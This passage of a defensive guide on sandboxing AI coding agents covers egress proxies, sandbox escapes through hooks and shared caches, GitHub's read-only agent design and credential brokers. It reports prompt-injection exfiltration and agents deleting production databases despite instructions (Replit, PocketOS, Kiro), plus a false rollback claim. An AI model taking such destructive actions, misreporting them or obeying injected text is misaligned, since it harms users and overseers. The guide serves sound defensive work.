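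TNG built two of the four sandboxes and ranked its own well, so the ranking is weak evidence. TNG also reports that Claude Code's sandbox left network access unrestricted and let the agent send out the `.env` file, whereas Anthropic says its sandbox denies network access by default. Turning off the permission prompts may explain the difference. The shop should test the exact configuration it plans to use rather than rely on either description.

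### Network rules

Network traffic leaving a sandbox is called *egress*. A typical arrangement sends it through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that relays permitted requests:

1. The sandbox gives the process no direct route to the internet.
2. The process asks the proxy to connect it to a host, such as a site that distributes software packages.
3. The proxy looks for the host on a list of permitted ones, called an *allowlist*, and refuses the request if it isn't there.
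4. If the host is on the list, the proxy forwards the traffic and records the request.

People can easily get the first step wrong by relying only on a proxy setting, usually an environment variable. Programs can read this variable when they start, but some ignore it. Anthropic gives the example of Node.js, whose built-in function for web requests ignores it by default. If there is another route out of the sandbox, such a program will bypass the proxy even if nobody intended it to. TechRadar describes a scale that grades the strength of sandbox controls from 0 to 4. A proxy setting that a process can ignore scores 1, while a kernel rule that nothing can undo once it applies scores 3.

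Because most web traffic is encrypted, an ordinary proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies, and a program can sometimes use a permitted name to reach a different host. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check more, but programs will trust it only if its certificate is installed inside the sandbox. A program can also send data out by looking up a host's address, since the name it looks up can contain the data. Docker therefore applies its network policy to address lookups as well.

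An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why these rules matter even when the model is hard to trick. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email asking them to run a prompt in Claude Code, and the employee did. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a check on whether the agent was doing what the user wanted would not have flagged it. A file rule could have kept the credentials out of reach, and a network rule could have blocked the transfer, regardless of who asked.

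### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for security weaknesses in AI systems, considers three controls mandatory against prompt injection:

1. Block network connections except to known, trusted destinations.
2. Block writing to files outside the workspace.
3. Block writing to configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace.

The operating system has to enforce the sandbox's limits, because a coding tool can inspect a command before running it but can't inspect what the command then does. For example, the tool might approve a command to run the tests, and the tests might then start another program that opens a network connection.

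The third control is needed, even though the agent is supposed to edit the workspace, because some files there contain commands that other programs run later. A *hook* is a command that runs automatically at a certain point, such as when a programmer saves a version of the code. A project's settings may also list commands for starting outside tools. If the drafting agent adds a command to one of these files, it could escape the sandbox without attacking it, because the command may later run on the engineer's laptop with all the engineer's access.

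Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of this kind of flaw in Claude Code. In the simplest, an attacker could put a hook in a project's settings file, and Claude Code would run it on startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports the same general pattern in four coding products, where trusted software outside the sandbox acted on files from inside it. Most of the flaws now have fixes, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

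Reviewing the changes afterwards may not catch such a file. Docker points out that Git keeps its hooks in a hidden folder that its normal list of changes leaves out. Clone mode keeps the agent from altering the hooks in the engineer's copy, but the engineer still has to check any build scripts and settings before running the fetched code.

NVIDIA also recommends six further controls:

- Block reading outside the workspace.
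- Put the whole coding application in the sandbox, including its hooks and tools.
- Give the sandbox its own kernel.
- Ask for fresh approval every time an action would break the isolation rules.
- Supply only the secrets that a task needs, preferably through a component outside the agent's reach.
- Delete or rebuild the sandbox regularly, so that old secrets and code don't pile up.

The shop can't treat the controls on reading and on secrets as optional. A drafting agent that can read the engineer's keys already holds credentials, even if it can't send them anywhere. Fresh approval deserves less confidence, because Claude Code users rarely refused a request. NVIDIA recognizes that approval can become habitual, which is presumably why users can't override its company-wide list of forbidden files.

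### Running the agent inside or outside

The shop can put the whole drafting agent in the sandbox, or keep the harness outside and run only its commands inside. Willison (2026) considered both in *External sandboxes for coding agents* and chose to keep the agent outside, to stop it from modifying itself or its immediate surroundings. He also thought a separate sandbox would have a clearer boundary that was easier to audit.

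He released three prototypes in November 2026. One runs Linux in an emulator written for web technology, another uses Apple's container software, and the third uses Microsoft's Quicksand with the QEMU emulator. All three accept commands in the same format, so the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi can use any of them. The sandbox can access only the folders that the user shares, and it has no network access unless the user adds a proxy.

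In Willison's demonstration, Pi runs on a Mac, but a command that prints the operating system's name returns Alpine Linux. This confirms that the command ran in the sandbox, but it doesn't test whether hostile code could get out. The demonstration also turns off Pi's built-in tools, which is essential because any tool still running on the Mac would be outside the sandbox.

Many packaged products put the agent inside the sandbox. Docker runs each agent in its own microVM, and OpenShell starts Claude Code within its sandbox. Amiet (2026) compares these two products with nono and Microsandbox in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, written for the security company Kudelski Security.

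Anthropic first ran Cowork's whole agent inside a virtual machine, so nothing outside had the authority to run a command without the sandbox. Claude Code, by contrast, has a process outside its sandbox that decides whether each command needs sandboxing, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user could lead it to make an exception. But whenever Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't start either, so it couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside, and says this had little effect on security.

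Anthropic also moved Cowork's local tool servers, which connect the agent to other software, from the virtual machine to the host. They had been hard to audit there, and some needed to work with programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

Keeping the harness outside the sandbox fits the four limits better, because the harness can make model calls without giving the candidate a route to the provider. This works only if every command and file edit goes to the sandbox. NVIDIA advises sandboxing the whole application out of the same concern, since a product that sandboxes only shell commands often leaves its hooks and other tools unrestricted. A shop that keeps its harness outside should turn off any tool that runs there without approval and remove the option to run commands unsandboxed.

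### A copy for each candidate

The shop might ask for several versions of the refund agent and keep the best. Each version would need its own copy of the code and data, which could take a lot of space. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes a *branch context*, which uses less space and combines a branch of the file system with control over the processes working on it.

The system first freezes the original files, *S*, and gives each candidate *i* a separate layer of changes, Δ*ᵢ*. When a candidate changes a file, the system saves the new version in Δ*ᵢ* and leaves *S* unchanged. The candidate then reads its changed files from Δ*ᵢ* and all others from *S*. This technique is called *copy-on-write*.

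Storing *N* candidates takes *S* plus the sum of their changes Δᵢ, instead of *N* full copies of *S*. For example, if the shop's test data takes up 10 GB and each of 20 candidates changes 0.1 GB, the total is 12 GB instead of 200 GB. Most of this saving disappears if the data is one large file and the system copies whole files, because changing a single order would then copy all 10 GB.

When a candidate finishes, the system can *commit* its changes to the original or *abort* and discard them. In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, the first candidate to commit wins. This is reasonable when any working answer will do, but the shop would get its fastest candidate, and Ark's failed patches showed that code can pass every available test and still be wrong. The shop should let candidates commit only to another draft, and change the shared version only through promotion.

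Separate copies also make the comparison fair. A candidate's score should depend only on *S* and its own work. Suppose two candidates use the same test database, and the first refunds order 118 and marks it as refunded. The second then correctly declines to refund it again. The scoring script counts a missing refund as an error, so the second candidate loses a point only because it ran later.

Copying the files is not enough to prevent this. The imitation payment service keeps its own record of refunds, so each candidate needs a fresh copy of that record too. Leftover processes can also interfere, which is why a branch context groups a candidate's processes together. NVIDIA suggests rebuilding a long-lived virtual machine weekly, but each candidate in a comparison should start with a new one. No system can take back an email that a candidate has already sent, so the sandbox has to block such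 actions.

Branching data also doesn't make it less sensitive. If the shop branches its real customer database, the branch contains real names and addresses, and a leak from it would do as much harm as a leak from the original, so made-up orders are safer to use.

### Hard cases

A push to a branch can start an automated build. Willison asked Claude Fable 5, working in the web version of Claude Code, to test a tool for running small virtual machines. The environment couldn't run virtual machines, so the agent added temporary build instructions to its branch, and GitHub's build machines ran the tests. Willison called this a creative solution and reported no harm from it.

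The branch kept the shared code unchanged, as intended, but the tests ran on a machine outside the agent's sandbox. If the shop's build machine held a key for installing software in production, the same kind of push could give unreviewed code access to that key. A push that starts a build should therefore count as running code outside the sandbox. An engineer can fetch the work without starting a build, as in Docker's clone mode, or the shop can build candidates in a sandbox with the same limits as the agent's.

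Agents in separate sandboxes may share a package cache so that each doesn't have to download the same software again. In a passage that Willison quotes, the cryptographer Matthew Green describes agents that discovered they could leave instructions for each other in such a cache, and the instructions changed what the other agents did. Each sandbox could protect its host and still fail to isolate the agents from each other. If two sandboxes can both read from and write to the same store, the candidates in them can influence each other as if they shared one sandbox. The cache can stay if the candidates can only read it and a component outside the sandboxes fills it, or if each candidate's changes go into its own copy-on-write layer.

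A permitted website may accept uploads. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its proxy allowed connections to them. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy let the files through because it checked only the destination, which was permitted.

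Anthropic concluded that permitting a site means permitting everything a program can do there. It added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so the attacker's key no longer works. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from others. This location makes the proxy less robust by Anderson's standard, since a process that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with it.

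The shop has the same problem with the site that supplies its software packages. If the rule allows access based only on the site's name, a candidate that obtained an account could publish a package there, as Mythos 5 did in one of Anthropic's incidents. The rule should allow downloads of approved packages and block uploads, which requires a proxy that can inspect each request.

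## Keeping candidates from changing production directly

An action is a *production change* if it alters something other people rely on now, such as the data they read, the software they run or the messages they receive. The definition depends on the action's effect because the same command can be harmless or serious depending on where it runs. Pushing code to the shop's server may save a draft or replace its website, depending on what the server does with it.

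A practical test is to imagine deleting the sandbox and the branch right after the action. If everything other people rely on would be the same as before the action, the action did not change production.

| Action | Why it changes production | What the candidate may do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a column to the live orders database | It may lock the table or break a program that expects the old layout | Run the script on a copy |
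| Publishing a package | Strangers can install it at once | Publish to a registry inside the sandbox |
| Sending a customer an email | The customer may act on it, and nobody can recall it | Send it to an imitation mail server |
| Merging into a branch that deploys automatically | The merge is also the deployment | Propose the merge |
| Writing to a test system that colleagues share | A wrong record can spoil their results | Write to its own copy |

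The package is borderline, since nobody relies on it when it is first published. But 15 outside systems installed the package that Mythos 5 published, so it makes sense to count anything that outsiders can pick up without a further check as production. The shared test system is also borderline, because a mistake there takes up an afternoon of colleagues' time rather than losing customers money. It still meets the definition, because mistakes there affect the people who use it.

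Automatic deployment needs the most attention. Once an engineer turns it on, every merge becomes a release, so a drafting agent that was already allowed to merge can change production, even though its permissions are the same.

### The Replit deletion and the AWS outage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on code and actions and told the agent not to proceed without his approval, but it deleted the live database. Fortune, citing his posts, reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand.

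The agent's replies included the explanation that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The fixable fault was that an agent doing development work could reach the production database. The freeze did not remove that access because it was only an instruction.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without risk to their code. The separation is the change that would have prevented the deletion while still letting the agent run commands. Better rollback helps only afterwards. (In the PocketOS deletion, the agent's access came through a credential.)

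In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had gone down for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, that the outage affected only a cost-reporting service in one region, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said it had introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

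The two accounts are largely compatible, since the newspaper described what the agent did and Amazon described why nothing stopped it. Amazon sells Kiro and has a reason to blame the permissions, but even its account supports the limit. An excessive permission is dangerous whether a person or an agent uses it, and Amazon responded by putting a second person between the engineer and production.

### How GitHub separates requesting from writing

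The code-hosting service GitHub builds this separation into Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents for tasks such as fixing documentation and writing tests. GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to write things it shouldn't and will abuse whatever legitimate channels it has. The agent therefore has read-only rights. It records its proposed writes, and a separate job carries them out after the agent has exited.

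If the shop used the product for its refund project, a run would go like this:

1. An engineer writes a workflow file listing the kinds of write the agent may request and how many of each, such as one pull request and three comments. A compiler turns the file into separate jobs with separate permissions.
2. The agent's job starts with a token that can read the shop's code and its *issues* (entries for bugs and tasks) but cannot change them.
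3. When the agent requests a write, a small server called the Safe Outputs gateway checks that the request has the right fields and adds it to a file as a line of structured data. It reports success to the agent, although nothing on GitHub has changed yet.
4. The agent exits, and its job uploads the file to GitHub's storage.
5. A detection job, which also has no write permissions, runs a second AI agent over the requests and code changes to look for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
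6. A write job downloads the file, checks the requests and performs those that pass.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets the order of the checks. The system checks the fields of each request, then the number of requests of each type. It removes dangerous content from the text and, if the workflow has a list of permitted sites, removes links to any others. It then checks which repository the request would change and fills in any placeholders, such as a reference to an issue that doesn't exist yet. It contacts GitHub to make the change only after these steps. If the shop allows three comments and the agent requests four, the system posts none of them. The agent can request changes only to its workflow's own repository unless the shop lists others.

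The specification states the separation as a rule about sets. Let *A* be the permissions of the agent's job and *W* the set of write permissions. Every workflow must satisfy

*A* ∩ *W* = ∅,

which means that the two sets have no common member. At the shop, *A* might contain permission to read code and read issues, while *W* contains permission to write code, write issues and write pull requests. Giving the agent permission to write issues, just to save a step, would put one permission in both sets and break the rule. The rule applies at every moment from the agent's start to its exit, so the agent must not acquire a write permission partway through either.

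Four requirements put the rule into practice:

- AR1, agent isolation: the agent can use only read-level tokens, and the credentials for writing stay in the later jobs.
- AR2, channel integrity: requests reach the write job only through GitHub's storage, which keeps an audit log and makes tampering evident. They may not travel through environment variables, network connections or shared folders.
- AR3, minimal permissions: each write job gets only the permissions it needs, so a job that creates issues can't change pull requests.
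- AR4, no route to more privilege: the agent can't obtain the write jobs' credentials by any means, such as a leaked file or an API.

AR1 covers the permissions the agent receives, while AR4 also covers anything it might find. A script can check AR1 by reading the compiled workflow, but GitHub relies on a manual security audit for AR4. If the auditors missed a leak, the agent's listed permissions would still look correct.

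The specification describes one way the separation could fail. A server that holds a GitHub token later runs Git in a folder that the agent can edit. The agent could plant a settings file there that names a different repository or gives Git a command to run. To prevent this, the server first consults a list of folders that the compiler produced. If it has to search for a folder, it uses a Git command that only reads a setting and won't run planted commands. It also checks the repository against the permitted list before pushing code. The agent still controls the content of the code, so GitHub relies on branch protection and review to catch bad changes.

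The shop would also have to extend *W* to include any permission that could change its production systems. GitHub's formula lists only GitHub permissions, so an agent with a password to the orders database could satisfy it and still delete every order.

The checks on type, number and target are deterministic, but they don't test whether a request is wise. A comment promising a customer a refund could pass them all. The detection agent might catch it, but GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains that this agent uses the same AI engine as the workflow, with different instructions, so it may miss the same problems as the first agent.

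### Protected branches and required reviewers

Opening a pull request shows the candidate to the shop's staff without changing the shared code. A *protected branch* is one on which the hosting service blocks certain operations. The shop can protect its main branch against direct pushes, deletion and rewriting of its history, and can block merges until particular tests pass and a set number of people approve. *Required reviewers* are people who must approve a change before it is merged, often because they are responsible for the files it affects. A change to the refund limit, for instance, might need approval from someone in finance.

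The service enforces these rules on its own servers, so deleting a line from the agent's instructions doesn't remove them. But the details matter:

- Administrators may be able to bypass the rules unless the shop applies the rules to them too.
- An approval may remain valid after someone adds more code, unless the shop tells the service to cancel it.
- The required tests are often files in the same repository, so a candidate could pass by weakening them. Changes to tests should need a person's approval, and the hidden tests should be kept elsewhere.
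- If the drafting agent uses an engineer's account, the service can't tell them apart, and the agent could approve a candidate that another account submitted. The agent needs its own account, without the right to approve.

### From the branch to the release

Suppose the refund agent passes its hidden tests on Monday and a reviewer approves it on Tuesday. On Wednesday the drafting agent corrects a typo in the refund agent's instructions and accidentally changes the £50 limit to £500. If the approval applies to the branch, the shop will release Wednesday's version based on Monday's tests.

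The verdict on a candidate has to apply to an exact version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties it to the versions of the software and the checker, and to the environment in which the check ran. A candidate that fails is corrected and resubmitted under a new identity, so nobody can edit software that already has a verdict.

The shop can do this with a *hash*, a short string calculated from a file's contents that in practice changes whenever the contents do. Write *H*(*x*) for the hash of *x*. The test system stores the record

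(*H*(candidate), *H*(tests), *H*(environment), pass).

Before installing a version, the release system calculates its hash and continues only if the hash matches the first entry. Wednesday's version has a different hash, so it needs new tests and a new approval.

The hash must cover everything the shop controls that affects the refund agent's behaviour, including its instructions, code, tool list, permissions and exact package versions. It should also cover the name of an exact model version. If the shop names only a model family, the provider could substitute a newer model without changing the hash, and customers would then deal with an agent that nobody had tested.

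Merging can also produce an untested combination if a colleague has changed the main branch in the meantime. The shop should test the merged code, build the software once and release that build, because rebuilding it later might bring in different packages.

A release system with its own account promotes the candidate to production. It holds the production installation key, which neither the drafting agent nor the reviewer has, and accepts only versions with a matching verdict and the required approvals. Jarmak distinguishes this kind of gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the release. The shop can find out which kind it has by rejecting a harmless candidate and then trying to release it.

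Before installing the new version, the release system saves the old one and a database backup in storage that neither the drafting agent nor the refund agent can access. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the live data and the recovery data were both exposed to the same failure.

Rolling back to the old software stops further wrong refunds but doesn't recover the money already paid, and restoring Monday's database would erase Tuesday's orders. The shop should therefore have the payment service enforce a daily limit on the agent's total refunds.

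### The same separation in scientific computing

Two scientific computing projects of late 2026 separate proposing a change from executing it, to different degrees. The stricter recommendations come from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, where agents help operate instruments and analyse data. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping separate records of a proposed change, its authorized execution and the verified recovery. Each approval should cover one change to one target, and the system should check the approval again before acting. Code that an agent writes to connect systems should go through the same reviewed release process as other production software.

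They also warn against treating a completed command as proof that a repair worked. The facility should measure again to see whether the affected service has recovered. At the shop, a message that the refund agent was installed successfully would not show that it is paying the right people.

Most of this advice is based on experience rather than measured results, but one deployed tool shows how the separation can work. It sends agents' requests to a queue that runs one operation at a time, so the queue rejects a request to move equipment during a scan. The queue can't stop other programs that control the equipment directly. When no scan is running, the tool moves equipment as soon as an agent requests it and leaves human approval to the harness. Du and colleagues say that a harness without an approval step will move hardware unreviewed.

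The other project, *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026), is an online workspace where agents help scientists write and run large computations on shared machines. Agents can edit freely inside the user's project and data folders. By default, they need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home folder, because an agent could otherwise loosen its own permissions by editing its settings unnoticed. Submitting a computation to the shared machines always requires approval, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

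In one case study, a computation that reconstructs images of a black hole failed twice because some of its software containers were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt them and resubmitted the computation, which completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure. The user had typed two prompts. The case shows that approval at a few important points can be compatible with fast work, but one successful case with no comparison doesn't show how much time the system saves.

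The agent in Pegasus AI Studio acts under the user's identity and submits jobs with the user's token. This makes a named person accountable for every job, but the scheduler can't distinguish the agent's submissions from the user's. That leaves the approval prompt as the main barrier between the agent and the shared machines. The shop needs a stronger barrier for refunds, with an agent account that can't release anything even if the prompt fails to appear.

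### When review cannot keep pace

Promotion depends on review, and AI systems can produce code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

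Developers began using AI at different times. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting, and used colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months to account for company-wide trends. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Their main estimate of the increase associated with AI itself was smaller, a factor of 1.46. They could not determine its exact size because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

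The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

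These percentages don't show how much reviewing people still did. If the volume and the shares are measured from the same starting point, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of a total three times as large.

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but their measures would miss unnoticed faults and code that was becoming harder to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI tools, with no limits on their use, so other companies may see smaller gains.

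The objection is therefore right that people will not carefully review everything. But a candidate waiting for review can't harm production, so a backlog only delays the shop's work. Production is at risk when staff clear the backlog by approving work they haven't read. The shop can limit how many candidates its agents submit, as GitHub's workflows do, and have people review only the changes that need it.

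### What automatic checks can promote

The limit requires a check by something other than the author, which need not always be a person. Automatic checks are enough when they cover everything important about a change, its effects are small, and the shop can reverse it quickly. On those criteria, the shop might divide its changes as follows:

| Change | Automatic checks alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
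| Up to three comments on internal issues | Yes | Staff can ignore or delete a bad comment |
| Correcting the format of internal documents | Yes | A program can confirm that only the format changed |
| Updating to an already approved package version | After a good record | Tests cover most effects, and the old version is available |
| Adding an unused column to the orders database | After a good record | The shop can rehearse it on a copy |
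| Deleting a column from the orders database | No | Restoring the data may lose newer orders |
| Raising the refund limit | No | Tests can't decide how much risk the shop should accept |
| Changing tests, permissions, network rules or release settings | No | The change could weaken later checks |

To judge whether a type of change has a "good record", the shop needs to know how often such changes go wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time AI saves, recommends about 3/*q* audits without an error before skipping review, where *q* is the highest acceptable error rate. If the true rate were *q*, the chance of *n* clean audits in a row would be (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *n* is 3/*q*. To skip review of package updates with an error limit of 1%, the shop would need about 300 clean audits. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000, which may be more package updates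 than a small shop ever makes.

This assumes that audits catch every error. If they catch only a fraction *d* of errors, the number of clean audits needed rises to 3/(*dq*). The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the shop's auditors were no better at spotting bad updates, the shop would need about 2,200 clean audits instead of 300.

A drafting agent's good reputation can also make reviews less thorough. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment with reviews of drafts that contained planted errors. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as 3%, although it was really 30%, 29 of 40 reviews didn't look anything up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When the instructions gave the true rate, every review looked something up and no wrong figure reached the client. The shop should therefore keep auditing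 a random sample of updates after it stops reviewing every one, and not tell the auditors how well the drafting agent has done so far. It should restart the count after a new model or a major change to the harness, because the old audits tested a different drafting agent.

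## Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Somebody can copy a credential and use it elsewhere, or the program that holds it can use it for the wrong purpose. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a security analysis of systems with several AI agents, lists these as separate threats.

Suppose the payment key is in the shop's sandbox and one of the sample complaints contains an injected instruction. If the instruction makes the drafting agent post the key to a web address, the attacker can issue refunds from their own computer for as long as the key works. *SUDP* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to use secrets without holding them, calls this "durable account compromise" because it outlasts the agent's session. The instruction could instead make the agent issue a refund itself, which loses money without exposing the key. Hiding the key from the agent prevents the theft of the key, but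 the agent can still issue the refund if something else will use the key whenever the agent asks.

### The confused deputy

The second threat is named after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates users' code, in a folder called SYSX. Engineers wanted the compiler to record which language features people used, so they let it write to files in that folder. The folder also held the company's billing records.

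Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

No secret leaked. The compiler had authority from both the engineers and the user, but no way to specify which it was using for each file. Checking the file name would not have helped much, because the folder held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Tymshare then let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

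His remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The engineers would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user who can't write to the billing file has no capability for writing to it, and so can't pass one to the compiler.

Agents make the problem harder because a harmful request can be hidden in an email, and a model's response to it is probabilistic. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only restriction. The payment service pays because it receives a valid credential, which identifies the caller but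 doesn't show that a stranger's email prompted the call.

The refund agent could fail in the same way. If its refund tool accepts any order number, a customer complaining about order 118 could add a sentence saying that order 119 needs refunding too. Ubl and Arora (2026), in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, advise against such tools because an injection can change a customer number that the agent supplies. They would instead give a support agent a tool that can reach only the current customer's data. At the shop, the harness could look up the logged-in customer's order when the conversation starts and create a tool that refunds only that order. The tool would then work like one of Hardy's capabilities, because the agent would not supply an order number.

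### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder lost the company's live database to a coding agent in April 2026. The following steps come from his own account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

1. On Friday 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's *staging environment*, a separate setup for trying out changes.
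2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a storage disk, at the cloud company Railway.
3. It needed a token to do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation Railway's API offered, including deleting volumes.
5. The agent sent one request. Railway asked for no confirmation, and the production data was gone in nine seconds.
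6. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they went too. The newest copy the founder could restore was three months old.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. As with Replit's agent, an explanation given afterwards is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also quoted a rule against running unrequested destructive commands, so it had been given the rule, but the rule did not prevent the deletion. Crane also blamed Cursor, because it had advertised guardrails in its documentation against commands that could destroy production systems.

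Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The founder had written that nobody could limit what a Railway token could access and that every token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab disputes both claims, saying that Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, but he concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

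They also differ on what was lost. When Crane wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab later reported that PocketOS had all its data back and that the backups had only appeared to be gone. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data, which probably reflects Crane's early account.

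It is unclear which single change would have stopped the deletion. A narrower token might not have been enough. The token types Abdelwahab lists differ mainly in the projects and environments they cover, and he mentions detailed permissions only for outside apps that act for a user. A token limited to staging would have been harmless here. But PocketOS presumably needed to manage its live services' domains, and a token for the live environment might still have been able to delete the live volume.

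After this incident, Railway began delaying deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). The delay would have let PocketOS undo the deletion, though the rental firms might still have been without their reservations until somebody noticed.

PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by running the agent where it could not find the token. This would not have required help from Railway, and PocketOS would not have had to foresee that an agent might delete a volume. The agent would also have been unable to use the token for anything else.

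Removing the token from that one file might not have achieved this, because secrets tend to be copied to other places. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* analysed secrets that a malicious-package attack had harvested from 6,943 machines, more than half of them automated build machines. Each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Starting with an empty sandbox and adding only the files a task needs is more reliable than cleaning a laptop. The shop should still scan those files first, since the project folder may contain a forgotten token.

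### Three ways to supply a credential

Many drafting tasks need no credential. But suppose the shop's drafting agent has to push its work to a branch in a private code repository, which accepts only authenticated requests. The shop could supply the credential in three ways.

#### A narrow, short-lived token in the sandbox

A service outside the sandbox issues a token that allows writes to only one repository and expires after an hour. The harness puts the token in an environment variable. When the agent runs `git push`, Git reads the token and sends it with the request, and the code host checks its permissions and expiry before accepting the push.

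*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends issuing such a token for each operation, with permissions based on the task. For example, an agent fixing a failing test would not get permission to change the system that builds and releases the software.

Giving a credential a short lifetime limits what a thief can do with it later, which matters because people are slow to cancel leaked secrets. Over 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. But a short lifetime does little against misuse by the agent itself, which only a narrow scope helps prevent. Even a one-hour credential lasts far longer than the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

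Anthropic decided not to rely on narrow tokens for Managed Agents, its service for running long tasks. In the service's first design, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that narrowing a token requires an assumption about what Claude can't do with it, and that the assumption gets weaker as models improve. Keeping a narrow token in the sandbox also breaks the second limit, because any process there can read it.

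#### A credential attached to a resource

For Git, Managed Agents instead uses the repository's access token to download the code while setting up the sandbox. It also connects the token to the local copy's *remote*, the setting that tells Git where to send changes. The agent can later run an authenticated `git push` without handling the token.

This resembles Hardy's remedy because the remote both identifies the repository and grants write access to it. If each token works for only one repository, the agent can't use that access on another by changing a name.

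Anthropic says that its tokens are never reachable from the sandbox where Claude's code runs, but it doesn't explain in its post how it keeps this one out of reach. Git ordinarily stores a token placed in the remote's address as plain text in the project's settings, and `git remote -v` prints it. If the shop builds its own version this way, the candidate can read the token. The shop can check by running that command inside the sandbox and searching the files there for the token.

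#### A broker

A *broker* is a component outside the sandbox that holds a credential and makes permitted requests for the process inside. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, builds one into its sandboxes, as described in Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026). The push would work like this:

1. The agent runs `git push`, and Git sends a request with no credential.
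2. The sandbox routes the request to a *handler*, a small program that runs outside it. The system decrypts the request first.
3. The handler recognizes the code host's name and copies the secret token into the request's headers, the lines of information sent ahead of its contents. In Cloudflare's published example this takes three lines of code.
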